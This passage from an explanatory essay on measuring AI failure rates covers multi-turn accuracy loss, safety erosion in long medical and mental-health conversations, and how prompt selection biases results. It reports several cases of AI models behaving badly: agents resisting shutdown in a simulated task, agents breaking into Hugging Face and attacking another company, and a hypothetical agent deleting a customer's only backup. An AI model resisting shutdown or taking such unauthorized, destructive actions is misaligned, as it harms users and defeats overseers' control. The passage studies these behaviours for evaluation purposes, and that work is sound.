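They also added a final message that repeated all the pieces. GPT-4o scored 59.1 without this reminder and 76.6 with it, compared with 90.9 when the list was the only message. The reminder contained everything in the list, so the earlier conversation must account for most of the remaining 14-point gap. Under all three tests this is the same situation, because by the end the user has asked for the same thing and supplied the same facts, so the lower score is a fault.

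Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, disagree about the cause. They argue that the models are capable enough but misread what the user intends, and they report that a method for correcting this greatly reduces the loss. Their argument matters most for the early messages, when the model has only part of the request and a guess may be reasonable. Once the user has supplied all the facts, a wrong answer is still a failure. Further training also appears to correct the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced a drop of at least 31% and then recovered 75% to 100% of it this way.

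The comparison is harder when users change their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) measured drops of up to about 30% in conversations where the user revised the request. Under the meaning test, the revised request is a new one, so an investigator has to compare the conversation with a single message that makes the same revised request to isolate the effect of history.

A conversation's history includes the model's own replies, which the user didn't choose. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much these replies matter, using the same split instructions with five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. After each conversation, they replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages unchanged and had the model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, this raised the score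 by an average of 2.7 points out of 100.

Replacing the replies also makes the history shorter, which might have helped by itself. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. In the 264 conversations that compared both methods, the gain was 6.8 points with the long replacements and 6.9 with the short ones, so the shorter history didn't explain the gain.

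They then replaced one of the model's replies at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the final score. Some of that improvement may be luck, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and the team had picked conversations with poor scores. Still, two people who send the same messages can get different final answers because the model replied differently along the way. The meaning test would not detect this cause, since it covers only what the user asked.

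### Safety in longer conversations

These studies measured accuracy, but OpenAI has described a similar weakness in ChatGPT's safeguards. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), the company acknowledged that the safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might direct a user to a suicide hotline when the user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its safeguards. OpenAI didn't say how often this happened or after how many messages.

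In *TAF-MED* (August 2026), Jamil and Schmitt reported rates for a narrower case. They used language models to help write 500 conversations, each with three user messages, and had physicians review every conversation. In the first message, the user describes a serious illness, announces a plan to self-treat and asks for guidance on medication. In the next two, the user pursues the same aim in other ways, for example by asking what doctors usually prescribe. Every model received the same user messages, with its own earlier replies in between. Jamil and Schmitt counted a response as unsafe if it gave guidance that would help the user carry out the plan.

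Across eight models, 26.4% of first responses, 63.0% of second responses and 53.1% of third responses were unsafe. Of the conversations that began with a safe response, 61.4% later included an unsafe one. This figure ranged from 24.4% for Grok 4.3 to 96.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jamil and Schmitt ranked the models by how often the first response was unsafe, then by how often a conversation that began with a safe response later included an unsafe one. Four of the 28 pairs of models changed order between the two rankings.

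At least one response was unsafe in 71.6% of the conversations. Three independent responses, each with a 26.4% chance of being unsafe, would already give about 60%, so the jump from the first response to the second is better evidence than this total that something changed during the conversation. Part of the jump may come from the kind of question, since the follow-ups were less direct than the opening request. The rate also fell at the third response, so it didn't simply rise as the conversation got longer.

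The three tests give different results for the follow-up messages. A question about what doctors usually prescribe means the same at the start of a conversation as after someone has said they plan to treat themselves. But a reasonable person would expect a more careful answer in the second case, and the model ought to give one. If a tester sent only the follow-up question, an informative answer would be correct, and the tester would learn nothing about the failure.

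Failures in mental-health conversations can develop more gradually. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 50 invented patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. The model playing the patients also judged whether a response breached a boundary, such as by guaranteeing that the patient would be fine or by taking on the role of a doctor. The first breach came at turn 9.21 on average when the patient followed a fixed plan, and at turn 4.64 when the patient adapted to the replies. The share of conversations with a breach was similar in both cases.

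The expectation and duty tests give different results when the conversation is longer. After a long and friendly conversation, a reasonable person would expect a warmer and more personal reply. But the model should not promise that nothing can go wrong, whether the user asks for reassurance at the start or at turn 15. An investigator who used the expectation test would put early and late requests for reassurance in different neighborhoods, and could treat the late failures as a separate problem. Under the duty test, early and late failures are the same fault.

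Other studies also find that many failures come after a good start. *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026), which tested mental-health support in a Chinese context, found that in most models, most violations came in later responses. Models built for mental-health support did worse overall than general-purpose open models. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed conversations of up to 101 messages in which a simulated user kept pursuing a harmful aim. Responses were mostly safe at first but became less so. The study doesn't attribute this to length alone, because a persistent user adds pressure as well as text.

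Some of the apparent decline in other tests may come from harder questions or from how the answers were scored. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real threads of patients' questions, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next, but a patient's second question may be harder than the first. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents, opening requests scored 2 to 16 points higher than second follow-ups. A scorer needs to see as much of the history as the model did, but this one didn't see the tool results from earlier in the conversation, so it could have marked down answers that correctly reused them.

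Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of its multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in difficult long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe.

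### What a single-message test can show about a late failure

The chance that a conversation contains a failure depends on every response in it. If hₖ is the chance of failing at response k when the model hasn't failed before, the chance of at least one failure in n responses is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

A test that uses only single messages estimates h₁, the chance of failure on the first response, so it can't distinguish two models whose risks differ only later in a conversation. Suppose that h₁ is 0.1% for both models. If the first model's risk stays the same throughout, a conversation with 50 responses has about a 5% chance of at least one failure. If the second model's risk rises to 1% after the tenth response, the chance is about 34%.

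To tell whether the risk of failure rises during a conversation, an investigator needs the failure rate at each response among conversations that had no earlier failure. A model with a constant 4% risk at each response would fail in about 56% of conversations with 20 responses, and in those conversations the first failure would come at response 9.2 on average. Cheng and colleagues found almost exactly this average with their fixed plan, so the average alone isn't evidence that safeguards weakened.

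After an incident, running the last message by itself can still help as a comparison. If the model fails as often without the history, the history wasn't needed. If it often fails with the history but never without it, something earlier in the conversation contributed. The single-message rate can't replace the rate for the whole conversation, so a low single-message rate doesn't prove that the incident was a fluke.

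To find out which parts of the history mattered, the investigator can remove or replace one part at a time, as Li and colleagues did with the model's replies. Anthropic tests whether its models can correct course in a conversation that has already become worrying. This test measures the risk late in a conversation without waiting for a new conversation to reach the same point.

A model's input may include more history than the visible conversation. OpenAI now has a model write short safety summaries of worrying earlier conversations, and ChatGPT can use these summaries for a limited time if a serious concern comes up again. The model could therefore receive different inputs when two users type the same messages. An investigator who saved only the transcript would omit the summary when rerunning the conversation.

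Long conversations are also uncommon in logs such as WildChat, so they have little weight in an average over real use. A model could become much less safe after 50 messages while its average hardly changed. On the duty test, a late mention of suicide is the same situation as an early one, but the investigator should still report the two rates separately, because a difference between them is the fault being investigated.

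### The same question from different users

A response can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested this with questions about health and personal finance. They based the questions on Reddit posts and removed all details about the person asking. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice then described fictional users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation.

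OpenAI's o3 model scored each answer for safety on a scale from 1 to 7, first without a user profile and then with one. Without a profile, the answers averaged about 5 (safe). For highly vulnerable users, the same answers averaged about 3 (somewhat unsafe). For users of medium vulnerability, health answers scored about 4 and financial answers scored about the same as without a profile. For users of low vulnerability, scores stayed the same or rose slightly, so o3 wasn't marking answers down just because it had more information.

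Kempermann and colleagues didn't check the judge's scores against those of human experts, and they warn that the exact numbers depend on the judge's instructions. They used only three profiles for each level of vulnerability in each topic. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, because the direction was the same for all three models in both fields.

In this experiment, the model received the same input whoever the user was, so the probabilities of its responses were the same too. Only the verdict on the response changed. The per-input failure probability p(x) therefore needs a second variable, p(x, u), where u stands for the user's circumstances. If s(u) is the share of people with those circumstances among everyone who sends input x, the failure rate for that input is

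Σ s(u) p(x, u)

Even the exact-input view, which was supposed to avoid judgments of similarity, has to take a position on which users count.

It is partly right to object that a model can't be at fault for ignoring facts that nobody gave it. If the model has no way to tell users apart, it has the same duty to all of them, and the duty test counts them as one situation. But that duty may include asking a question or mentioning who should not follow the advice. An investigator can also count harm separately from fault. A vulnerable user is harmed just as much when the model had no warning, and someone deciding whether to offer the product to patients needs to know how often this happens.

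Users might solve the problem by describing themselves. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five personal facts to each question and collecting new answers. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the scores from a judge who knew nothing about the user. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that people said they were most likely to share. The two lists had an average of 4.5 of their top five facts in common for health questions and 3.75 for finance. This suggests that people would tell the model roughly the right things, but that current models didn't adjust their advice enough.

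A change in a developer's standards can also change which users belong together. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had previously specified one ideal behavior for all users, and that it had begun adding protections for those it knew to be under 18. The duty test would put an adult and a teenager with the same question in one neighborhood under the old policy, but would separate them under the new one whenever ChatGPT knows the user's age. After the change, a model that still treated them identically would count as faulty rather than consistent.

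### Why an average over users can hide the fault

When the right answer depends on the user, a model that gives everyone the same answer must be wrong for somebody. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question about dieting. The usual advice is safe for 900 and dangerous for the other 100, who have a history of eating disorders that is included in the information given to the model. A more cautious answer would be acceptable for anyone. Model A gives everyone the usual advice. Model B gives the usual advice to the 900 and the cautious answer to 90 of the 100.

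| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate if the scorer imagines an average user | 0% | 0% |
| Failure rate if the scorer knows each user | 10% | 1% |
| Failure rate among the 100 people at risk | 100% | 10% |
| Share of people who get the usual advice | 100% | 91% |

A scorer who imagines an average user can't tell the models apart. A scorer who knows the users can, but model A's 10% average could still suggest occasional mistakes, when the model fails every person at risk. Worse, an investigator who treated all 1,000 people as being in the same situation and tested for consistency would prefer model A, because its answer never changes. Here the answer should change when a person is at risk, whereas in averaging over paraphrases, a change in the answer suggests that something irrelevant has influenced the model.

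Some differences between users should not affect the answer. If a model gives correct arithmetic to someone who writes confidently and wrong arithmetic to someone who writes hesitantly, it has made a mistake on the duty test. The investigator therefore has to decide, for each user characteristic, whether the right answer depends on it. If it does, the investigator should report a separate rate for each group.

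### The shutdown dispute

Researchers disagreed in 2025 about whether adding a clearer instruction had removed a fault or only hidden it. Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, had reported that some agents resisted shutdown during a simulated task. In the post *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind team investigated why. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of math problems and told it partway through that it was about to be shut down, which would prevent it from finishing. They ran 1,000 episodes with each of three instructions.

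| Instruction given in advance | Episodes in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None about shutdown | 7% |
| Comply if a shutdown notice appears | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over everything else | 100% |

The team counted a failure whenever the model didn't comply immediately, even if it complied soon afterwards. This is stricter than Palisade's measure, so the two teams' rates aren't comparable.

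Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguity was the main cause. The user had asked the model to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but hadn't made clear which took priority. With the priority instruction, compliance stayed at 100% even when the team told the model a newer model would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their episodes with each version of the priority instruction. All three models complied every time when the shutdown request came after they had finished the problems, even without a clearer instruction. The team didn't rule out a mild preference for staying on, but thought this environment couldn't measure it.

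These clean records don't rule out a low failure rate, and the team said that resistance might reappear with more samples or in a modified environment.

In the first critical comment under the post, a reader argued instead that a model can work out that being shut down would interfere with almost any goal, and may resist for that reason unless an explicit instruction outweighs it. On this account, the priority instruction overruled the model's reasoning rather than clearing up a misunderstanding. The model could still reason the same way elsewhere, and developers can't write an instruction for every bad action that might result.

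A member of the team replied that two explanations should be kept separate. A model may resist shutdown because it would interrupt the task the model has just received, or because the model acquired a general tendency during training to preserve itself. The team member argued that the first explanation could account for all the results, and that they were therefore little evidence for the second. The commenter rejected the distinction because reasoning from the task at hand would itself make resistance appear across many different tasks.

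The compliance rates don't show which side is right, because both sides would expect a clear priority to make the model comply more often. But if the commenter's explanation is right, an instruction about shutdown will not prevent other unwanted actions that would help the model finish its task. An investigator could test this by keeping the priority instruction and giving the model an opportunity to take a different kind of shortcut.

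Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance without eliminating it. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wording in its own environment and found it less effective than the wording DeepMind had written. Both teams intended to say that shutdown came first, so the two instructions are nearly the same by the meaning test. The 100% result therefore applies to one team's wording, and an operator who wrote a third version couldn't assume it would work as well. Most of the paraphrase studies found that rewording had little effect, but they tested questions with one correct answer rather than conflicts between two instructions.

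The model may also have understood the situation differently from the people who designed the test. In 33% of the failures with no advance instruction, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. There were fewer failures after it had been told to comply, but the figure for those was 89%. A model that treats the notice as part of a puzzle is responding to a different situation from one that takes it as real, even if the wording is identical.

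Each test of sameness gives a different failure rate for these 3,000 episodes. On the meaning test, each added instruction makes a new request, so there are three rates, 93%, 16% and 0%. On the expectation test, a reasonable person might expect immediate compliance only from an agent that had been told to comply, so the last two versions belong to one neighborhood, and their average is 8%. On the duty test, an agent that should always accept shutdown is in the same situation in all three versions, and the average is about 36%.

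Both averages give each version of the instructions equal weight, but operators wouldn't use the versions equally often in practice. An operator who writes the agent's instructions can use the three separate rates to choose a version. A regulator who can't control what operators write needs an average over the instructions operators actually use, including those from operators who didn't think to mention shutdown.

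## How to choose the prompts without choosing the answer

Someone who has already seen the results of the shutdown experiment can report almost any failure rate from it. A developer could report only the version with the priority instruction (0%), and a critic could report only the version with no instruction about shutdown (93%). Both figures are accurate, and both people could say they had picked the natural description of the situation.

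Readers have more reason to trust a failure rate if the prompts were chosen for some reason other than to make it high or low. Legal scholars have argued for years about whether data can determine this kind of choice. Some AI researchers instead fix their choice before they know the results.

### How tuning a test can create an effect

Selection can distort a result even when nobody wants a particular number. Järviniemi and colleagues had to rewrite their scenarios until unsanctioned behavior appeared. Such rewriting makes it easy to commit a mistake they call circular analysis, in which an investigator uses the same failures to build a test and to explain what the test found.

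In one example, an investigator writes a scenario in which people threaten to discontinue a model, and the model behaves well. The investigator changes details until one version makes the model misbehave, then removes only the threat and sees less misbehavior. Almost any change to that version would probably lower the rate, because the investigator kept it for the failure it produced with the threat in place. Because of this effect, called regression to the mean, the drop doesn't show that the model had been trying to preserve itself.

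An invented example shows how large the false effect can be. Suppose one scenario text in 20 happens to combine details that make a model fail 30% of the time, and the model fails 1% of the time on all the others. Adding or removing a threat produces a new text with its own 1 in 20 chance, so threats have no effect on average. An investigator tries versions with a threat until one fails 30% of the time, then removes the threat. The expected rate is now

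0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1% ≈ 2.5%

The threat seems to have multiplied the failure rate by 12. If the investigator had tuned the scenario without a threat and then added one, the same arithmetic would have made threats seem to make the model safer. In practice, two versions of a scenario share many details that affect the failure rate, so the false effect would usually be smaller.

More runs don't correct this mistake, because the investigator measured the failure rate correctly but explained it wrongly. They could run the tuned scenario another 1,000 times and find 30% again, since the model really does fail that often on that text.

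Järviniemi and colleagues tested their rewrites on random combinations of the factors they were studying, rather than on the combination they thought most likely to cause failures. They looked for changes that raised the average failure rate across all combinations. In the invented example, this would mean including the threat in a random half of the trial runs. The investigator would then be as likely to keep a version because the model failed without the threat as because it failed with it, so the selection wouldn't favor either side of the comparison.

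The team also chose the models for these trials at random. If they had tuned every scenario on one model, that model would probably have looked worse than the others for the same reason.

The team thinks these precautions protect its main comparisons between factors, but admits that it is hard to tell how well they worked. The precautions don't make the absolute rates more typical, since the team still kept scenarios with a high average. In its terms, the precautions help with construct validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to) but not ecological validity (whether the results hold in natural settings).

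### Anecdotes and complete records

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, partly inspired this care. Järviniemi and colleagues cite it for the complaint that such research is anecdotal and lacks clear hypotheses and proper controls.

Summerfield and colleagues compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Allen and Beatrix Gardner, for example, tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. Researchers in the field relied on anecdotes and failed to set up meaningful baselines or control conditions, which made motivated reasoning easy. Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers to analyze the signs statistically. Terrace had begun as an enthusiast, but his results were negative, and funders withdrew from the field after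 he published them.

An anecdote about a language model has the same weakness, because it omits the number of attempts. A striking transcript could be one of five runs or the worst of 5,000. It could come from the only scenario the researchers wrote or from the last of 60 versions. The equivalent of Terrace's record would be a log of every run, including those of abandoned versions. Järviniemi and colleagues accept tuning a test if the aim is only to show that a failure can happen.

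### Whether data can pick the class

In court, opposing sides openly favor reference classes that support their own case. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) describes a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill. In most American courts, she can get her case to a jury with studies showing that exposure at least doubled the risk. She will therefore want a class with a low background risk, such as women under 50 with no family history of cancer. The company she is suing will point out that she smokes or takes hormone supplements, which puts her in a class with a higher background risk.

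A jury's common sense doesn't help much. Jurors would reject an arbitrary class, such as women who own blue handbags and like sushi, but neither side will propose one. Each will propose a plausible class that favors its own case, as the developer and the critic did with the shutdown results.

Cheng proposes choosing a reference class the way statisticians choose a model. Suppose a statistician wants to predict students' grades from their hours of study. A straight line may miss part of the pattern, while a very flexible curve can fit random variation in the data and then predict new students' grades badly. Cheng argues that an overly broad class is like the line and an overly narrow one is like the flexible curve. Statisticians have formulas that balance fit against complexity, and a court could use one to compare the two sides' classes.

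An investigator can use Akaike's information criterion, 2k − 2 ln L, to decide whether two kinds of request belong in one class. Here k is the number of failure rates estimated separately, L is the probability of the observed results if those estimates are correct, and a lower score is better. If a hypothetical agent fails on 2% of calm requests and 6% of urgent ones, the investigator could compare the score for one shared rate with the score for two separate rates.

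| Runs of each kind | Calm failures | Urgent failures | Score for one shared class | Score for two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 3 | 35.6 | 36.5 |
| 200 | 4 | 12 | 136.4 | 134.0 |

The shared class scores better with 50 runs of each kind, but the two separate classes score better with 200, even though the observed rates are the same. This makes sense for prediction, because a small sample can't support fine distinctions. But a developer who wants to keep urgent requests inside a larger class could use this to do so by testing less.

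Cheng says that no one knows how to find the best possible class, and his method only compares the classes that the parties propose. That is enough for a court, but an AI developer that investigates its own incident has no opponent, so there may be nobody to propose a class that would make it look bad.

### Prediction, judgment and purpose

Cheng was partly answering Allen and Pardo, who argued in *The Problematic Value of Mathematical Models of Evidence* (2007) that mathematical models explain much less about the value of legal evidence than their supporters assumed. In their view, people have to argue about which class is better and finally use their judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* illustrates the objection with a man injured by an unidentified bus. One company owns 75% of the buses in town, but it may not own 75% of the buses on that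 street, or of those running at that hour.

Allen and Pardo argue that a court should compare explanations instead of frequencies. If a man accused of killing his wife had been having an affair, the court would ask how well the affair fits the prosecution's account and the defense's, not how often unfaithful husbands commit murder.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nance (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference*, grants that reference class problems are everywhere but denies that they rule out formal analysis. He also denies that people who use such analysis assumed that each item of evidence has one correct class which anyone can find without judgment. Allen and Pardo accept that formal models can be useful but object to treating a model's answer as the correct value of the evidence.

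Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, offers a simpler rule than Cheng's. The right class contains the cases that share every feature known to be relevant, and a feature is relevant if it is correlated with the outcome. His main example is Charles Shonubi, who smuggled heroin from Nigeria through Kennedy Airport in New York. The court had to estimate how much he had carried on seven earlier trips. Shonubi also collected tolls on a bridge, but there was no reason to think that toll collectors smuggle unusual amounts, so his job didn't belong in the definition of the class. Franklin therefore amends Reichenbach's rule so that only relevant features narrow the class, because irrelevant ones shrink it without improving it.

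Franklin admits that his rule fails when too few cases share all the relevant features. This was also the problem with Alfred, who was the only Canadian former Boy Scout at the rodeo. Researchers studying language models can often create the missing cases. If a model fails often on urgent requests and rarely on requests in French, they can write urgent requests in French and test the model on them.

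Even with unlimited data, both methods can give the wrong class for some purposes. Suppose a model fails 41% of the time on one wording of a request and 1% of the time on every other wording. With enough runs, Cheng's method and Franklin's would both put the unusual wording in a class of its own, because the wording helps predict failure. That is right for a forecast, but an investigator checking whether the model treats the same request consistently has to keep all the wordings in one class, since the difference in their failure rates is the fault being investigated.

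A measure of predictive fit can't determine which of these questions an investigator should ask. Kotsoglou (2022) argues similarly about law in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, where he says that the decision whether to judge a person by group statistics reflects legal and moral values, such as personal autonomy, and isn't a scientific finding. An investigator therefore has to choose a purpose before data can help.

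### How many wordings to test

After choosing a class of prompts, the investigator can pick which ones to test at random. But if the sample is small, the measured failure rate still depends heavily on which prompts are drawn. For example, nine in ten paraphrases of a request might fail 1% of the time and one in ten might fail 41% of the time. The mean failure rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%. An investigator who can do 1,000 runs has to decide how to divide them among paraphrases.

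If the investigator uses all the samples on one paraphrase, the result will nearly always look precise. Nine times in ten it will be close to 1%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points. Otherwise it will be close to 41%, with a margin of about 3 points. Neither range includes the true mean of 5%, because the margins reflect only the randomness within one paraphrase.

To get the full error, let pᵢ be the true failure probability of paraphrase i, and suppose that the investigator runs it n times. The observed rate is pᵢ plus an error due to luck in those runs. Across paraphrases, pᵢ has a variance of V. For a given paraphrase, the luck has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n, which averages N/n over all paraphrases, where N is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The two sources are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and the observed rate for one randomly chosen paraphrase has a variance of V + N/n. Averaging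 over m independently chosen paraphrases divides this by m, which gives the formula used earlier for rewordings:

V/m + N/(mn)

In this example,

V = 0.9 × (0.01 − 0.05)² + 0.1 × (0.41 − 0.05)² = 0.0144

N = 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.59 = 0.0331

The standard error is the square root of the total. All four plans below use 1,000 runs, so only the first term differs between them.

| Paraphrases, m | Runs of each, n | V/m | N/(mn) | Standard error |
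|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0144 | 0.000033 | 12.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | 0.00144 | 0.000033 | 3.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 0.000144 | 0.000033 | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0000144 | 0.000033 | 0.7 points |

Ten paraphrases are too few to estimate the failure rate reliably. There is a 35% chance that none of them is dangerous, in which case the investigator will report about 1%. There is a 39% chance that exactly one is, which gives about the right answer, and a 26% chance that two or more are, which gives 9% or higher. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent would give a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, when the true figure is 3.8.

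Small samples also make it easy to choose the answer. A developer who draws three sets of ten paraphrases has a 72% chance of getting at least one set with no dangerous wording, and could report only that set. With 1,000 paraphrases, drawing a new set would hardly change the result.

The best number of runs per paraphrase also depends on the cost of preparing each paraphrase. If preparing and checking one costs as much as c runs, the most efficient number is √(cN/V). In this example, that is about seven runs per paraphrase if c is 20.

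An investigator who runs each paraphrase only once can still find some of the dangerous wordings in a second stage. Of 1,000 paraphrases, about 50 will fail on their single run, and about 41 of those will be dangerous wordings. Running each of the 50 another 20 times would easily separate the two kinds, since a dangerous wording would fail about eight times and a safe one would usually not fail at all. The 5% estimate should come only from the first stage, because the investigator chose the 50 for having failed.

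### Screening rewordings without seeing the results

Someone has to check that the paraphrases keep the original meaning, and the answer can influence this choice too. A reviewer who knows that a wording caused a failure can nearly always find a small difference in meaning to justify rejecting it. If a reviewer checked 100 paraphrases from the example and rejected only five of the ten dangerous ones, the mean would fall from 5% to 3.1%, and the 5% rejection rate would look normal.

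In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this by settling the texts and screening decisions, with no further changes, before testing any model on them. They wanted three rewritten versions of each of 250 logical-reasoning questions: one with different words, one with different grammar and one with irrelevant text added. They collected 746 candidates and had an AI system check them. It approved 707, rejected 10 for breaking grammar or other rules and 18 for changing the meaning, and marked 11 as uncertain.

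About 5% of the candidates were dropped, the same share as in the example, but here the tested models' answers couldn't have influenced which ones were dropped. The frozen decisions can still be wrong, and Hu and colleagues say the approved texts are "not certified semantic equivalents". An investigator could have people check a sample, also without showing them the results, and report the rate with and without the uncertain cases.

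Their later results give a reason to vary more than the wording. They tested Qwen3-32B, an open model, on rewritten questions with the answer options in four different orders. Of 32 rewritten questions that turned a right answer into a wrong one, 28 did so in only one of the four orders, and none did so in all four. A wording that seems dangerous may therefore be dangerous only in combination with another detail. An investigator who keeps every other detail fixed will measure the effect of wording under only one arrangement. Choosing incidental details at random for each run avoids this limitation with little extra effort.

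### A procedure for incidents

The following procedure combines these ideas. It is not an established method, and none of the works discussed here tests it as a whole. It is for an investigator who has one recorded failure and wants a failure rate that doesn't depend on knowing the results in advance.

1. State the question in one sentence. "Was this response a rare draw?" and "How often will customers experience this?" need different prompts.
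2. List several nested classes, each containing the one before it, and give the weights for each. Name the class that answers the question. Fix the scorer, the sampling settings and the number of runs as well, and deposit the plan where outsiders can see its date.
3. Produce the rewordings and other variants, and have someone screen them who doesn't know how the model responds to any of them. Then freeze the set.
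4. Draw inputs at random from each class according to its weights, and run them. For an average, use many inputs with few runs each.
5. Report the rate for every class on the list, with a standard error that includes the variation between inputs. Report how many variants the screening removed, and mark any change made after the first results.

For example, an agent might have deleted a customer's only backup after the customer asked it to free up disk space. The investigator's plan could contain these classes:

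| Class | Weights | Source of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The exact input | All on one input | Saved record of the incident |
| Rewordings of the customer's last message | Equal | Generated, then screened blind |
| The same request with other histories and tools | As frequent as in use | Operator's logs, plus the rewordings |
| All requests to free up space | As frequent as in use | Operator's logs |

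Under the plan, the developer and a critic may still prefer different rows, but neither can leave out the other's row afterwards. If they disagree at the start, each can name a class and the investigator can test both. This restores the opposing parties that Cheng's method depends on.

### The access it requires

An outsider can test rewordings of a prompt on any public model, but most of the procedure requires help from the developer. Rerunning the exact input requires the saved record and the same version of the model, and testing the widest classes of prompts requires logs.

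METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, called for this kind of access in 2026, after agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a security test that July. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run all the models involved in a serious incident and reproduce the behavior in similar situations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It also asks for complete transcripts or the environments in which the agents worked, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data.

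OpenAI gave METR partial access. Two METR employees and a contractor worked at OpenAI for six days and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) notes that they couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after it attacked another company, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The shutdown was understandable, but it meant that the investigators couldn't rerun the agents' inputs or try similar ones on the model. The agreed scope also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

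OpenAI assembled the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Nobody could use that set to estimate how often agents joined the attack, because it contained only agents that showed signs of having joined. OpenAI later provided 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used an unauthorized message board where the attack was organized. Because this search selected agents whether or not they went on to join the attack, it is a much better basis for estimating a rate, although only for agents that found the board.

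### Weak points of the procedure

The investigator of an incident already knows that at least one input failed. Including that input in the wider classes can bias their averages. In the example with a mean of 5%, the incident probably involved one of the wordings that fail 41% of the time. Averaging that wording with nine random paraphrases gives an expected rate of 8.6% instead of 5%. The investigator can avoid this by leaving the incident's wording out of the random sample and reporting its rate separately.

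A dated plan doesn't prove that the developer wrote it before seeing any results. A developer could test 20 classes of prompts in private, then publish a plan that features the most flattering one. An independent body that chose the classes or drew the prompts itself would be harder to suspect. A complete log of the developer's earlier runs would also help, but outsiders would have to trust that it was complete.

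Random draws can miss rare failures, since even a thousand runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%. The investigator can also search for rare failures, but should report the results separately instead of including them in the average.

A fixed plan can also turn out to be bad. The investigator might discover halfway through that the scorer misses half of the deletions, or that the customer's deadline mattered more than the wording. Keeping the plan would then produce a useless figure. The investigator can correct the plan and publish both sets of results, but readers will have to judge whether the correction was honest.
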